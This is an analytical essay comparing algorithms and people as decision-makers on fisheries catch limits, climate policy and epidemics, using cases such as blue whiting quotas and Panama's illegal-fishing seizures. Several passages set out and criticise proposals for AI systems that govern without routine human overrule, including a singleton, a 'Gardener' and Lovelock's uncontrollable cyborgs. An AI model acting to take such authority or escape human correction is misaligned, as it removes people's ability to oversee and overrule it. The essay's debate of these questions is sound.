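# Algorithms and people as decision-makers on climate change, overfishing and epidemics

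## What is being decided, and by what kind of algorithm

Climate change, overfishing and epidemics are what social scientists call collective-action problems. Each party, whether a country, a fishing fleet or a person with a cough, gains by carrying on as before, while most of the harm falls on others. All would be better off if everyone showed restraint. Governments respond by deciding how much restraint to require, of whom and when. Algorithms already supply many of the numbers behind those decisions. An algorithm here means any fully specified procedure that turns data into a decision or a recommendation, from a one-line formula to a large neural network. People disagree about whether an algorithm should advise the people in charge, apply a rule they agreed on beforehand, or make the decision itself.

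Many of these problems concern a common-pool resource, meaning one that is hard to keep people from using and where each person's use leaves less for others. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, give ocean fish and the global atmosphere as examples. Fish caught by one fleet are no longer available to others. Every country can emit greenhouse gases, but the atmosphere can take only so much before the climate changes. Epidemics fit the definition less well because catching a virus doesn't use up a shared stock of health, although patients do compete for hospital beds. The incentive is the same, however, because someone who goes to work while infectious earns wages but puts others at risk.

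### A hundred drivers

*Social Impact*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. A hundred people each choose between driving and walking. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of damage to the environment, which all hundred people share equally, so each bears 1. Walking is worth 1 to the walker and does no damage. Each person therefore gains 9 by choosing to drive (10 minus 1), compared with 1 by walking.

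Driving is better by 8 however many other people drive, because if *k* of them do, driving yields 9 − *k* and walking yields 1 − *k*. So all hundred drive. Together they gain 1,000 and do 10,000 of damage, a total of −9,000, or −90 each. If everyone had walked, each would have had 1. But a person who walks while the other 99 drive ends up at −98, which is worse than the −90 from driving.

The textbook's remedy is a tax of 99 on driving, equal to the damage each driver does to the other 99 people. This is an instance of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a general scheme for charging people for the harm their choices do to everyone else. With the tax, driving has a payoff of −90 and walking a payoff of 1, so everybody walks. Any tax above 8 would have the same effect in this example. But Poole and Mackworth point out that somebody has to persuade people to adopt the tax, and that people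 who walk only because of the tax still want to drive. They also note that real environmental costs are hard to compute, in part because they depend on how much weight a society gives to the future, which AI cannot settle.

### Finding the right level, and getting people to keep to it

Every problem of this kind requires somebody to find the right level of restraint and somebody to get everyone to keep to it.

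In the driving example, the right level is obviously no cars at all. It would be less obvious if driving were worth 200 to five of the hundred people because they carry patients to hospital. The total would then be highest with only those five on the road, and all hundred would have a reason to claim to be among them. The right level is harder still to find in real cases, such as how many tonnes of catch a fish stock can bear or how fast emissions must fall. These are questions of measurement and prediction, and an algorithm may answer them very well.

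Even with a perfect answer, each driver would still be 8 better off driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes collective-action problems from coordination problems. Two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different churches have a coordination problem. Their interests agree but they lack information, so a phone call would fix it. In a collective-action problem, people's interests conflict. An algorithm can therefore be good at finding the right level without doing anything to secure compliance.

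Fisheries have failed at both tasks. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, trace the collapse of northern cod off Canada in part to bad estimates. During the 1980s scientists believed that the stock was rebuilding, and the government allowed large catches and subsidised new boats. The scientists had treated several distinct populations as one stock and relied on figures from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishers doubted the estimates because they were catching smaller and smaller fish. The catch limits were too high, so obeying them fully would not have helped much.

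The same article compares two fisheries in Maine. Officials set the rules for inshore groundfish (cod and its relatives) using models that fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. Lobster fishers played a large part in writing their own rules, and compliance was very high. The two fisheries differ in more than their rules, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. But it suggests that the tasks are less separate than the arithmetic implies, since people who distrust a model have one more reason to ignore the limit based on it.

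### A tonnage, a price and a date

In fisheries, the decision is usually a yearly limit on the total tonnage that fleets may take from a stock, officially called the total allowable catch. Few public decisions suit an algorithm better, because the limit is a single number, it is set every year, and new surveys then show roughly how the stock responded.

For climate change, the decision is either an emissions path, which sets how much a country or the world may emit each year, or a carbon price, which is a charge on each tonne emitted. The tax of 99 is a small-scale version of a carbon price. The results take decades to appear, so nobody can test a policy and revise it many times. Climate change also may not be a collective-action problem in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the label for nations that persist through time, because they all end up worse off if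 none of them cuts emissions. Among individuals it finds the situation "worse than that", because people who are now old and rich pass most of the harm to the young and the future poor, and are no worse off for it. If that is right, no algorithm can find an emissions path that is in everybody's interest.

Nations can sometimes manage the second task on a global scale. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern compare carbon dioxide with the gases that destroy the ozone layer. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the growth of the ozone-destroying gases slowed and then roughly stopped, while carbon dioxide kept rising.

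In an epidemic the main question is timing. Officials decide when to start testing and whom to test, when to close schools or businesses, and when to reopen them. Each infected person can infect several more, so a week's delay can lead to many more infections. New data arrive daily, which helps an algorithm, but they are late and incomplete, and people change their behaviour in response to the news.

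### Formulas, trained optimisers and language models

The oldest kind of algorithm used on these problems is a fixed formula, written out in full, so anyone who enters the same inputs gets the same result. The rule for blue whiting, a small fish that trawlers catch in huge quantities in the north-east Atlantic, fills about a page and a half of an international agreement. Its inputs are less transparent than the rule itself because the stock estimate comes from a separate statistical model.

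With a trained optimiser, people specify the objective (the quantity to maximise or the target to reach) and the program finds the rule. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a stated reward over time. For a fishery, the program would try a catch limit in a simulated sea. The simulator would return the next year's stock and a score, such as the tonnes landed minus a heavy penalty if the stock collapsed. After a very large number of simulated years, the program would keep the pattern of choices that had scored best. That pattern may be stored as thousands or millions of numbers inside a neural network, which nobody can read as a rule. It is also only as reliable as the simulator, and the scientists who misjudged northern cod would have built the same error into theirs.

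A general language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Developers don't have to build it specifically for fisheries. An official describes the stock, attaches the survey reports and asks for a catch limit, and the model returns a number with reasons. It can take in material that a formula has no input for, such as a letter from the inshore fleet. But it has no stated objective for the fishery unless the official supplies one, and rewording the request can change the limit it recommends.

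We can learn little about one kind of algorithm from another kind's good record. For example, decades of experience with page-long formulas are weak evidence about how well a neural network will perform, and weaker evidence about a chatbot.

### One catch limit under three arrangements

The kind of algorithm is separate from the power people give it, as the case of blue whiting shows. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises governments around the North Atlantic, published its catch advice for 2026 in September 2025. *Blue whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) in subareas 1–9, 12, and 14* (ICES, 2025) forecast 3.6 million tonnes of spawning fish and recommended a catch of no more than 851,344 tonnes, 41% below the previous year's advice.

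Suppose first that the algorithm's number is only advice and people are free to decide otherwise. Ministers would read it, think about idle boats and fish-processing jobs, and choose a limit. States set mackerel limits in the same waters this way, and they have no agreed long-term strategy for the stock (ICES, 2025). For 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes. The Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom "noted" the advice and set the total at 299,010 tonnes, 71% higher, according to the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025).

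Decision-makers who are free to depart from scientific advice sometimes set catch limits at or below it. EU ministers kept the 2027 limit for central Baltic herring below the scientists' figure, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*. The mackerel total for 2027 matched the advice, at 352,938 tonnes, according to the Russian trade outlet Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

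The catch limit for blue whiting is set by a harvest control rule, a formula that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a permitted catch or fishing rate. People choose the goal and the algorithm, and the output becomes the decision except in circumstances named beforehand. The EU, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Norway adopted the rule in 2016, and the United Kingdom joined in 2021. The European Commission's *Agreed Record of Conclusions of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) records that the five parties met in London that October and accepted 851,344 tonnes, exactly the formula's figure. They accepted a 41% cut in a single year without bargaining over the total. The rule may not fully explain this agreement, because the cut that ICES advised for mackerel was deeper, at 70%, and harder to accept.

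People still shape the result under a pre-agreed rule. ICES's model estimated the number of young blue whiting entering the stock in 2025 at 16.9 billion. Other surveys indicated a higher number, so the scientists replaced that estimate with the long-term average of 22.0 billion before calculating the catch. The parties can also rewrite the rule. They had promised to review it by the end of 2021, and at the London meeting they noted that the review was overdue.

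Machine authority means that a machine decides and people cannot routinely overrule it. Nobody manages blue whiting this way. If they did, a program would use surveys and catch reports to set the limit for 2026, and the limit would bind every fleet without a meeting in London. Ministers could not trade it against something else, and scientists could not substitute a different estimate of young fish unless the designers had allowed for it. People would still have chosen the program's objective, and might keep a way to shut it down in an emergency.

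All three arrangements, as described so far, deal with the total. The parties to the blue whiting rule have never agreed how to share that total out, so each sets its own quota, and the quotas add up to too much. The figures from ICES for recent years look like this:

| Year | Limit under the rule (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 752,736 | 1,038,736 | 38% |
| 2023 | 1,359,629 | 1,733,169 | 27% |
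| 2024 | 1,529,754 | 1,797,260 | 17% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 1,447,054 | 1,751,013 | 21% |

ICES estimates that the fishing rate in 2025 was 0.68, more than twice the rule's target of 0.32. It also warns that its finding that the rule is safe may no longer hold, because its test did not include catches that exceed the limit every year. A machine with authority over only the total would face the same problem. To stop the overshoot, it would also need authority over each country's share and a way to enforce the shares at sea, which is much more power than setting the total. For 2027 the states have again accepted the formula's total, 1,064,191 tonnes, and Fishnews reports that each party will again set its own catch.

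## The case for letting machines decide

The four governments that set the 2026 mackerel limit far above the scientific advice had boats to keep busy and voters to answer to. Some people conclude from cases like this that politicians shouldn't have the last word on shared problems. The idea has a following, since, as the philosopher Theodore Lechterman notes in *The Perfect Politician*, 51% of Europeans in a 2021 survey supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

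1. Human institutions handle shared problems badly, and the causes are lasting. Politicians' terms are shorter than the time a fish stock or a climate takes to recover, each government answers to one nation, and officials decide similar cases differently from one year to the next.
2. A machine can be free of these causes. It has no election to win and no country, and it can apply the same standard every time.
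3. Its decisions would therefore be better on average than people's, and it could give reasons for them.
4. Bad decisions on these problems cost so many lives and livelihoods that whoever decides better should decide.
5. So people should hand these decisions to machines.

The writers below each supply a part of this argument. Several of them describe a world run by machines without recommending it.

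### Why the failures last

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains the trap with an imaginary lake in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost on Slate Star Codex of an older text that he says no longer fully reflects his views. A thousand identical fish farms share the lake, and in clean water each would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

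Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they start to copy him. By the time 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600, which is less than he made when everyone filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300. Even then, no farmer gains by switching his filter back on, because that costs him $300 and spares him only $1 of damage. The farmers could sign a pact, but each would earn the most if everyone else signed and he didn't.

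Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't filter. The king stands for government regulation, and there is no machine in the story.

Alexander used the lake again in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, where he argues that governments fall into traps of their own. Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children, is his name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value because their rivals will. A politician who wants to end subsidies to big companies may lose those companies' donations to an opponent who would keep the subsidies. One who wants shorter prison sentences will be blamed if a single released prisoner kills somebody. Members of Congress benefit from pleasing their own districts at the country's expense. That may be why, in the figures he gives, 9% of Americans like Congress,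 but 62% of those who know who their own representative is approve of that person. If Alexander is right, electing better people won't help much, because they would face the same pressures.

That factual claim is only partly true. Alexander blames the loss of Canada's northern cod on resistance to regulation, but an incorruptible king who relied on the scientists' mistaken estimates would also have allowed too much fishing. Governments also sometimes succeed, as they did with the ozone layer and the 2027 mackerel limit.

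### A ruler with no rivals

If everyone who could enforce a solution is also competing for something, one option is an enforcer who doesn't have to compete. Alexander thinks people dismiss the argument for monarchy too quickly, since a king has no election to win, but he acknowledges that the country would depend on one man's whims. Real kings also have to keep their generals and officials loyal, so they compete like everyone else. Even a well-run country would still have to keep up with ruthless neighbours.

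Alexander therefore ends by calling for a "Gardener", a machine far more intelligent than people that shares human values and rules over everything. Of the writers discussed here, he comes closest to concluding that machines should decide. His condition is that the machine must share human values, because he thinks one that powerful with the wrong goal would destroy everything people care about. His argument doesn't support giving such power to a program just because it forecasts fish stocks well.

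The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called the general idea a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a moral code that enforces itself because everybody follows it. All of them could solve global coordination problems, a term Bostrom uses broadly to include conflicts of interest such as arms races.

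Bostrom predicts that a singleton will probably form eventually, but he says singletons can be good, bad or neutral. When one state among many is badly run, some of its people can leave, other states may overtake it, and their success may inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no such outside checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

To stop countries from overshooting the blue whiting limit, a program would need some of a singleton's power over them.

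Somebody would also have to install the machine, and a farmer who hopes to be the only one outside the filter pact will hope to be the only one outside the machine's control. Countries might still find it easier to agree once on a machine than every year on how many tonnes to catch, because they don't yet know in which years they would lose out. But then they would bargain over the machine's objective. A country with a large fleet and a government facing an election would press for one that favours big catches soon, and the machine would pursue that objective for years. Even consistency depends on the kind of machine, and a language model may not be consistent.

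### Machines that need a cool planet

The British scientist James Lovelock distrusted human decision-makers. He is known for Gaia theory, which treats the Earth's living things, rocks, air and oceans as one system that keeps the planet fit for life. In a 2010 Guardian interview, quoted on his website's page *Lovelock on Climate Change*, he said people had not yet evolved to be clever enough to handle climate change. According to Jenny Diski's *Too Stupid*, he also said it might be necessary to put democracy "on hold for a while", as countries do in a major war. He was talking about suspending elections, and the remarks quoted in these two sources don't mention machines.

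Lovelock turned to machines later, in his 2019 book *Novacene*. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract adapted from the book, he predicts that new beings will arise from today's AI systems and become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than people. He expects humans to have no more control over them than a pet has over its owner. This didn't frighten him, because he thought the cyborgs would need a cool planet too. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock* (2019), he said their own interests would oblige them to help keep it cool, perhaps with mirrors that reflect sunlight away from the Earth.

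Lovelock's forecast is about evolution, and nobody in it decides to hand control to machines. It does offer a reason why a machine powerful enough to overrule everyone would keep looking after the climate, which advocates of machine decision-making tend not to explain. Lovelock argues that the machine would want the same climate as people do. But he says that the cyborgs will need organic life "initially at least". According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, he also raises the possibility that they will ask why they should stay on Earth, or replace plants' photosynthesis with an electronic substitute. And even a machine that always wanted a cool planet might not care how people fared on it.

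### A senator for every citizen

César Hidalgo, a physicist who builds tools for exploring public data, would automate the legislature. In a 2018 TED talk, he called elected representatives a weak spot, because a democracy can be captured through them or through the way people choose them. Citizens don't have the time or attention to vote on everything themselves. In 2015 and 2016, the US House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000.

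He suggested that each citizen train a software agent on data such as their reading habits, social media activity or psychological tests. An algorithm chosen from an open marketplace would use the data to predict how that citizen would vote. The agent could then act as the citizen's own senator, reading every bill and voting on it, either automatically or after checking with its owner.

In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo denies that he is proposing to replace existing democracies, although the talk circulates as a bold idea to replace politicians. He wants unofficial trials with non-binding results, and says that neither most people nor the technology is ready for more. The technical part of that warning is out of date. He complained that Amazon's voice assistant couldn't understand his song requests in Spanish, which a current language model would handle easily.

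Unlike Alexander's Gardener, Hidalgo's agents are supposed to represent their owners' preferences, so they would inherit any short-sightedness or national loyalty. They could still help within a country. The hundred drivers would all be better off under the tax, so their agents would all vote for it. But suppose the drivers were divided into twenty countries of five people, each with its own senate. If one country adopted the tax while the other 95 people went on driving, its residents would end up at −94 instead of −90, so agents that represented them perfectly would vote against it.

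### Better than the people in charge

In *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans than of AI* (2023), Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist, and Adam Waytz, a professor of management, make the more modest claim that human decision-making was a far bigger threat to humanity than AI was at the time. They complain that people ask whether a machine does a task perfectly, when they should ask whether it does better than humans. Their most striking evidence comes from war games involving weapons of mass destruction, in which senior leaders leaned towards starting catastrophic attacks. In the critical decisions they had examined, AI did better than people in nearly all scenarios.

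That evidence is indirect. Cerf and Waytz's other examples include car crashes, medical diagnosis, bail and hiring, but no catch limit, epidemic or emissions path. They also report that in most cases people came to agree with the AI's choice after thinking harder. This supports using AI as an adviser at least as well as it supports letting it decide, since people who can see the better option when given time don't need to be overruled. Setting a yearly catch limit allows that time, though an epidemic may not. Cerf and Waytz themselves favour humans working with AI on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

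A 2026 essay from the research group Forethought goes further and argues for handing decisions over, mainly because AIs should make much better decisions than people on a range of consequential subjects. But its author is very worried about AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of people living now, and so wants the decisions to go to AIs that revise their judgments in response to philosophical argument. This is a problem for anyone who values machines for their consistency, because a machine that never changes its objective will preserve any mistake people made in choosing it, while one that does may end up pursuing something no government or voter agreed to.

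### From deciding better to being entitled to decide

It is an empirical question whether human institutions keep failing, whether machines can avoid the causes of those failures, and whether machines decide better, at least once people have settled what counts as better. The claim that whoever decides better should decide is a moral one, so a record of setting good catch limits cannot prove it.

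Even if only results matter, an average can leave out a lot. Suppose ministers allow a catch of 500,000 tonnes a year for ten years, 5 million tonnes in total, and leave a healthy stock. A program allows 700,000 tonnes a year for nine years, then the stock collapses and there is nothing to catch in the tenth. The program's total is 6.3 million tonnes, so its average over the decade is higher. An average also doesn't show who gains. A program could raise the total catch while ruining one country's fleet.

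A machine with authority should also be compared with people who already have its advice, since a good algorithm can serve as an adviser. The two arrangements give different results only where people would have departed from the advice. Giving the machine authority prevents both bad departures and good ones. The mackerel limit for 2026 looks like a bad one, but the scientists who set aside the model's estimate of young blue whiting may well have been right. Supporters of machine authority therefore need evidence that the bad departures do more harm than the good ones prevent, which is harder to get than evidence that the algorithm beats unaided people.

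Even evidence that machines make better decisions would not by itself establish their right to decide. A financial adviser who would reliably earn a client more money still has no right to take over the client's bank account. The argument also needs the premise that good results give someone the right to impose decisions on others, which many political philosophers deny.

Defenders can answer that an epidemic, unlike a bank account, isn't a private matter. High stakes do sometimes justify coercion, as when a health officer quarantines an infectious traveller who would rather go home. But the officer's power comes from a law that limits when she may use it, and a court can overrule her. High stakes may therefore justify giving someone the power to compel people, but they don't show that this power should go to a machine that people cannot routinely overrule.

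### The Green Leviathan

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, asks what would become of political freedom if people accepted this kind of argument for the sake of the climate. The title of Coeckelbergh's *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people need an all-powerful ruler, the Leviathan, to save them from the violence of life without government. A Green Leviathan would be an AI that governs humanity to save the planet. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), Coeckelbergh also compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks free will is a burden the Church should relieve people of.

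Coeckelbergh describes two ways such a government could take away freedom. It could interfere directly with what people want to do by forbidding activities such as driving a petrol car. Or it could nudge them, for example by making meat-free meals the easiest to choose. Nudging leaves every option open, but he objects that it bypasses people's reasoning and so gives them less control over their own choices. In his view, a machine could therefore be a paternalistic ruler without forcing anyone to do anything.

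Coeckelbergh admits that the scenario is science fiction. He also accepts that climate change will get worse if people just do as they like, and that some coercion seems necessary. But he argues that nobody has to choose between unlimited freedom and dictatorship, because European countries already regulate pollution heavily while leaving people a good deal of freedom. This is a good answer to the claim that only an all-powerful ruler can make people show restraint. The argument is weaker between countries, because one country's laws don't stop another from free riding, and Coeckelbergh himself would prefer solutions above the national level. In the blue whiting agreement, for example, the parties accepted a deep cut without such a ruler forcing them, but nothing has made them keep to the total.

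He has since been blunter. In remarks to Turkey's Anadolu Agency, reported in *AI development must be guided by global unity, ethics* (2024), he called letting AI run governments "very dangerous" and said the danger lay in people who might use it to dominate others. If he is right, a machine with no country and no election to win would not take self-interest out of the decision, because control of the catch limit or the lockdown would pass from ministers to whoever could alter the program.

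## The case for keeping the decision with people

Coeckelbergh fears that someone will use the machine to dominate others. The obvious safeguard against this is to leave the final decision with governments and their officials. People who want this disagree about how much help to take from algorithms. Some would use them widely as advisers, because people decide better when they can see what is happening and what each option would do. Others doubt that better information will change much. They think climate change and overfishing persist because powerful people gain from them, and that a larger role for AI would distract from the conflict with those people or narrow what the public can argue about.

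### Machines as advisers

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends two kinds of tool. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true and what is likely to happen, for example by forecasting a policy's effects. Coordination tools help groups with competing interests reach agreements and keep them. A negotiation program could test a vast number of possible deals and propose one that every side prefers to the status quo, and a verification program could check whether each side was keeping its promises. An AI adviser might therefore help ensure compliance as well as find the right level of restraint.

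Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure*, a 2025 chapter by Wolfram Barfuss, Victor Galaz and others, describes existing language models that summarise climate research and national climate pledges. Farming, city and shipping interests in a Dutch flooding project compare AI-generated protection strategies. The chapter also describes a simulated economy in which one program learned to set taxes while simulated people learned to respond in their own interest. The program's tax policy beat several established ones on both total welfare and equality, though only in the simulation.

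RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), by the decision scientist John Hollywood, describes a way to draft policy with a language model. The user describes the goals, the budget and the people with a stake in the outcome. The model then plays those people, criticises the draft from each one's point of view, keeps the changes that improve it overall, and repeats the process. When Hollywood's team tried this on a strategy against violent crime, the draft was more detailed and fitted the evidence better than one they got by simply asking for a strategy. He still thinks such drafts are fit only to start a discussion among people. The Stockholm chapter warns that language models can give a biased or flattened picture of the people they imitate, especially marginalised groups, so a simulated inshore fisher might accept a plan that real fishers would oppose.

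People who want algorithms only to advise argue that a forecast can't settle the hardest part of the choice. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a higher catch limit would save 400 jobs this year and raise the chance that the fish stock collapses from 5% to 10%. Whether the jobs are worth the risk depends on how much people care about saving them and about avoiding a collapse.

### Twenty-one boats off Panama

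Fisheries monitoring already divides the work this way. The Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area in the Pacific off Panama, covers about 67,900 square kilometres. Its rules ban longlining, in which a boat sets a line with hundreds or thousands of hooks. Patrols can't watch an area that size, and boats can switch off the signals that report their position.

Panama's environment ministry therefore asked for help from Skylight, an AI platform that analyses satellite images and ships' signals. Skylight's *Tip and Cue Case Study* explains that partners set the platform to order a high-resolution satellite image automatically whenever a vessel entered the area without broadcasting its position. An image from 17 January 2025 showed 16 longliners inside. The authorities had spotted the first intruder a week earlier and told the boats to leave. According to Mongabay's *Panama conducts large illegal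 fishing bust in protected Pacific waters* (2025), the crews ignored the warnings because earlier ones had never led to enforcement. On 20 January the authorities began seizing boats.

People then had to work out what the boats had been doing. A longliner often moves slowly for long periods, which can look like fishing when it isn't. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels, studied the whole voyages of 14 boats to tell fishing from ordinary sailing, according to its paper *From Detection to Deterrence*. In several cases, the analysts also found boats travelling below six knots on an irregular course, which Panamanian law forbids inside the area.

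Officials found it much harder to decide on penalties. Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025 for fishing* (2026) reports that government files put the number of boats at 21. The fisheries regulator dropped its cases against all seven seized boats because several carried no tracker and none had fishing gear in the water. A lawyer for an environmental group objected that two did have trackers and that the law required the rest to carry them. The regulator fined the owners of the other 14 boats but reduced eight of those fines on appeal, one to zero, because it couldn't show how much of the tuna came from the protected area. The largest remaining fine was $12,000. Fishers protested that the boats had only been passing through.

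Even a perfect image would not have settled which law applied or what fine was fair. Wanwoo Nam, a legal scholar, argues more generally in Eurasia Review's *AI Can Detect Illegal Fishing, But It Cannot Save The Ocean Alone* that an alert is not proof of a crime, and that officials have to check it against licences, gear rules and seasons. He also warns against treating small-scale fishers as suspects just because they lack sophisticated tracking equipment.

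The seizures may have reduced illegal activity in the area. Global Fishing Watch reports that it fell within a year, and a ministry official told Grist, in an article that Global Fishing Watch sponsored, that vessel activity had declined substantially. Global Fishing Watch and the ministry both have an interest in reporting a decline, and tracking data can miss boats that carry no tracker or turn it off. Politics may also explain much of any decline. The environment minister championed the seizures, and since 2019 the European Union had been warning Panama to control its fisheries or risk a ban on its seafood.

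An algorithm can still have a large influence when officials remain in charge. Skylight detects about 290,000 vessels a week, and an AI agent flags suspicious ones for people to review. Since nobody can examine every vessel, the software largely determines which ones officials look at, and a person may never review a boat that it wrongly passes over. The evidence is also mixed on how much human review improves a machine's decisions.

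Other systems count fish. In Belgium, scientific observers sample only 1.5% of fishing trips, Michael Allen reports in an article on the EU-funded OptiFish project. The project's partners are testing cameras and software that recognise species and track each fish along a conveyor belt to avoid counting it twice. In one test on six similar-looking species, the software matched fish correctly about 90% of the time. Such data could help scientists avoid another mistake like the one over northern cod, but people would still decide how much to catch.

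### When governments ignore the advice

Governments have often ignored good advice, as four of them did when they set the 2026 mackerel limit, and this is the best reply to the advisers' case. 80,000 Hours itself complains that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. It suggests that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, not foreseeing the consequences, or failing to find a solution less harmful to everyone. But the mackerel ministers already had the scientists' figure, so a clearer forecast might not have changed their minds.

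Coordination tools are meant for conflicts like this, but verification helps most when each side would keep an agreement if it could be sure the others would. The blue whiting parties can already see how far they overshoot, but they continue because they have not agreed on shares. A negotiation program might find a division they would all accept, or it might find that none exists because each party prefers its present quota to any share the others would offer. The Stockholm chapter concedes that disputes over values and over who gets what lead to political gridlock, and that using AI properly does not guarantee success.

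Advocates can answer that the freedom to reject advice does more good than harm, because some advice is bad. That claim is about results over many decisions, and it could turn out to be false. The case for keeping algorithms advisory would be much weaker if governments with excellent algorithms kept deciding as badly as before, or if a long record showed that departing from the advice usually made things worse by the decision-makers' own stated goals. For monitoring, Nam proposes checking whether false alarms fall, investigations become more reliable and ecosystems recover. By that standard, seizing more boats in the Cordillera de Coiba would be weak evidence of success unless its fish and sharks also did better.

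### Problems of power

Sceptics think the advisers have misunderstood the problem. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that societies remain unsustainable because of how power is distributed, and that an AI asked for a solution would tell people what they already know. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, likewise blame social, economic and political obstacles for the failure to stop climate change. They add that efficiency gains can save less energy than expected, because a factory that needs less energy for each item may make more items.

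The record on emissions supports part of this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, published its first report in 1990. By 2018, yearly carbon dioxide emissions had risen by about 60%, according to *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). People emitted 872 billion tonnes from fossil sources between 1990 and 2019, more than the 804 billion tonnes of the previous 240 years. Stoddard and colleagues reviewed nine kinds of explanation for the rise and found that power played a part in all of them. For example, companies that profit from fossil fuels paid think tanks to mislead the public, and rich countries resisted talks about fair shares. The review's organisers favoured contributors who could criticise orthodox views, which may have made this conclusion more likely. Thirty years of rising emissions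 show that knowledge wasn't enough, but they don't show that more knowledge would be useless.

The sceptics also disagree with many economists about whose interests conflict. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that climate politics is mainly a fight within each country over who wins and who loses from climate policy. Their evidence is that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riders. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that this evidence is consistent with standard models of collective action. In the driving example, for instance, nobody's best choice depends on what the others do. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence for free riding is missing.

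The dispute affects what an algorithm could usefully do. If countries hold back on cutting emissions mainly because they fear that others will cheat, a program that reliably measures everyone's emissions would help. It would do little to persuade a government that holds back because its coal miners would lose their jobs.

### How AI could narrow climate politics

In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (2025), Ruth Machen and Warren Pearce go further and argue that AI could make climate politics worse. They mainly mean machine learning, which finds patterns in data. They start from the claim that people disagree about what climate policy is for, so there is often no single best policy. In their view, democratic politics lets opponents fight over real alternatives, and a decision gets its legitimacy partly from that contest.

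They then argue that AI would remove alternatives before people could debate them. It needs machine-readable data, so it tends to leave out knowledge that is hard to quantify. A farming program that maximises yields and carbon savings, for instance, may push aside inherited practices that protect the wider ecosystem. Somebody must also decide how much weight each goal gets, and the public may be unable to see that political choice inside the software. Programs trained on past data can also repeat old injustices.

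For example, suppose a program compares plans for a fishery by tonnes landed and by the chance that the stock stays healthy. Plan A lands 400,000 tonnes with a 95% chance of a healthy stock, and plan B lands 600,000 with an 80% chance. Neither is better on both measures, so the program shows both to ministers, who still have a real choice. Plan C lands 390,000 tonnes with a 94% chance and keeps the small inshore harbours in business. Plan A is better on both measures, so the program discards plan C and ministers never hear of it. Machen and Pearce's worry therefore applies even to a program that offers several options and leaves the decision to people.

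Machen and Pearce also expect fewer people to have a say. They have seen computer models move influence from ecologists and atmospheric physicists to modellers and statisticians, and they expect AI to move more of it to software engineers and to private companies in the United States and China. The public can now question a chatbot about climate reports, but Machen and Pearce point out that this gives people no part in the decision.

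Finally, they argue that it may be unclear who answers for the result, because responsibility is spread over many people and machines. They contrast this with a state of emergency, when people know who holds the emergency powers and those powers are supposed to end. AI could speed up decisions in the name of a climate emergency with no obvious person in charge and no end date. They predict that people shut out in these ways will resist. In 2020, British students protested in the streets against a model that had calculated their exam grades, and the government backed down.

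These are predictions, and much of the evidence behind them comes from outside climate policy or from older kinds of model. Machen and Pearce also accept that AI can expose illegal deforestation and pollution, but say this improves accountability only where governance is strong. Panama's dropped cases fit that warning. Machen and Pearce want AI built for specific tasks and treated as one source of knowledge among many, rather than banned. Experts and the public would debate its findings and the values built into it, and would also consider knowledge that is hard to measure. Someone who favours using algorithms as advisers could accept all of this. *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse* (2026) similarly calls for openness and wide participation, and warns that treating the climate crisis as a problem to optimise can hide its structural and ethical roots.

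### Opaque models and opaque officials

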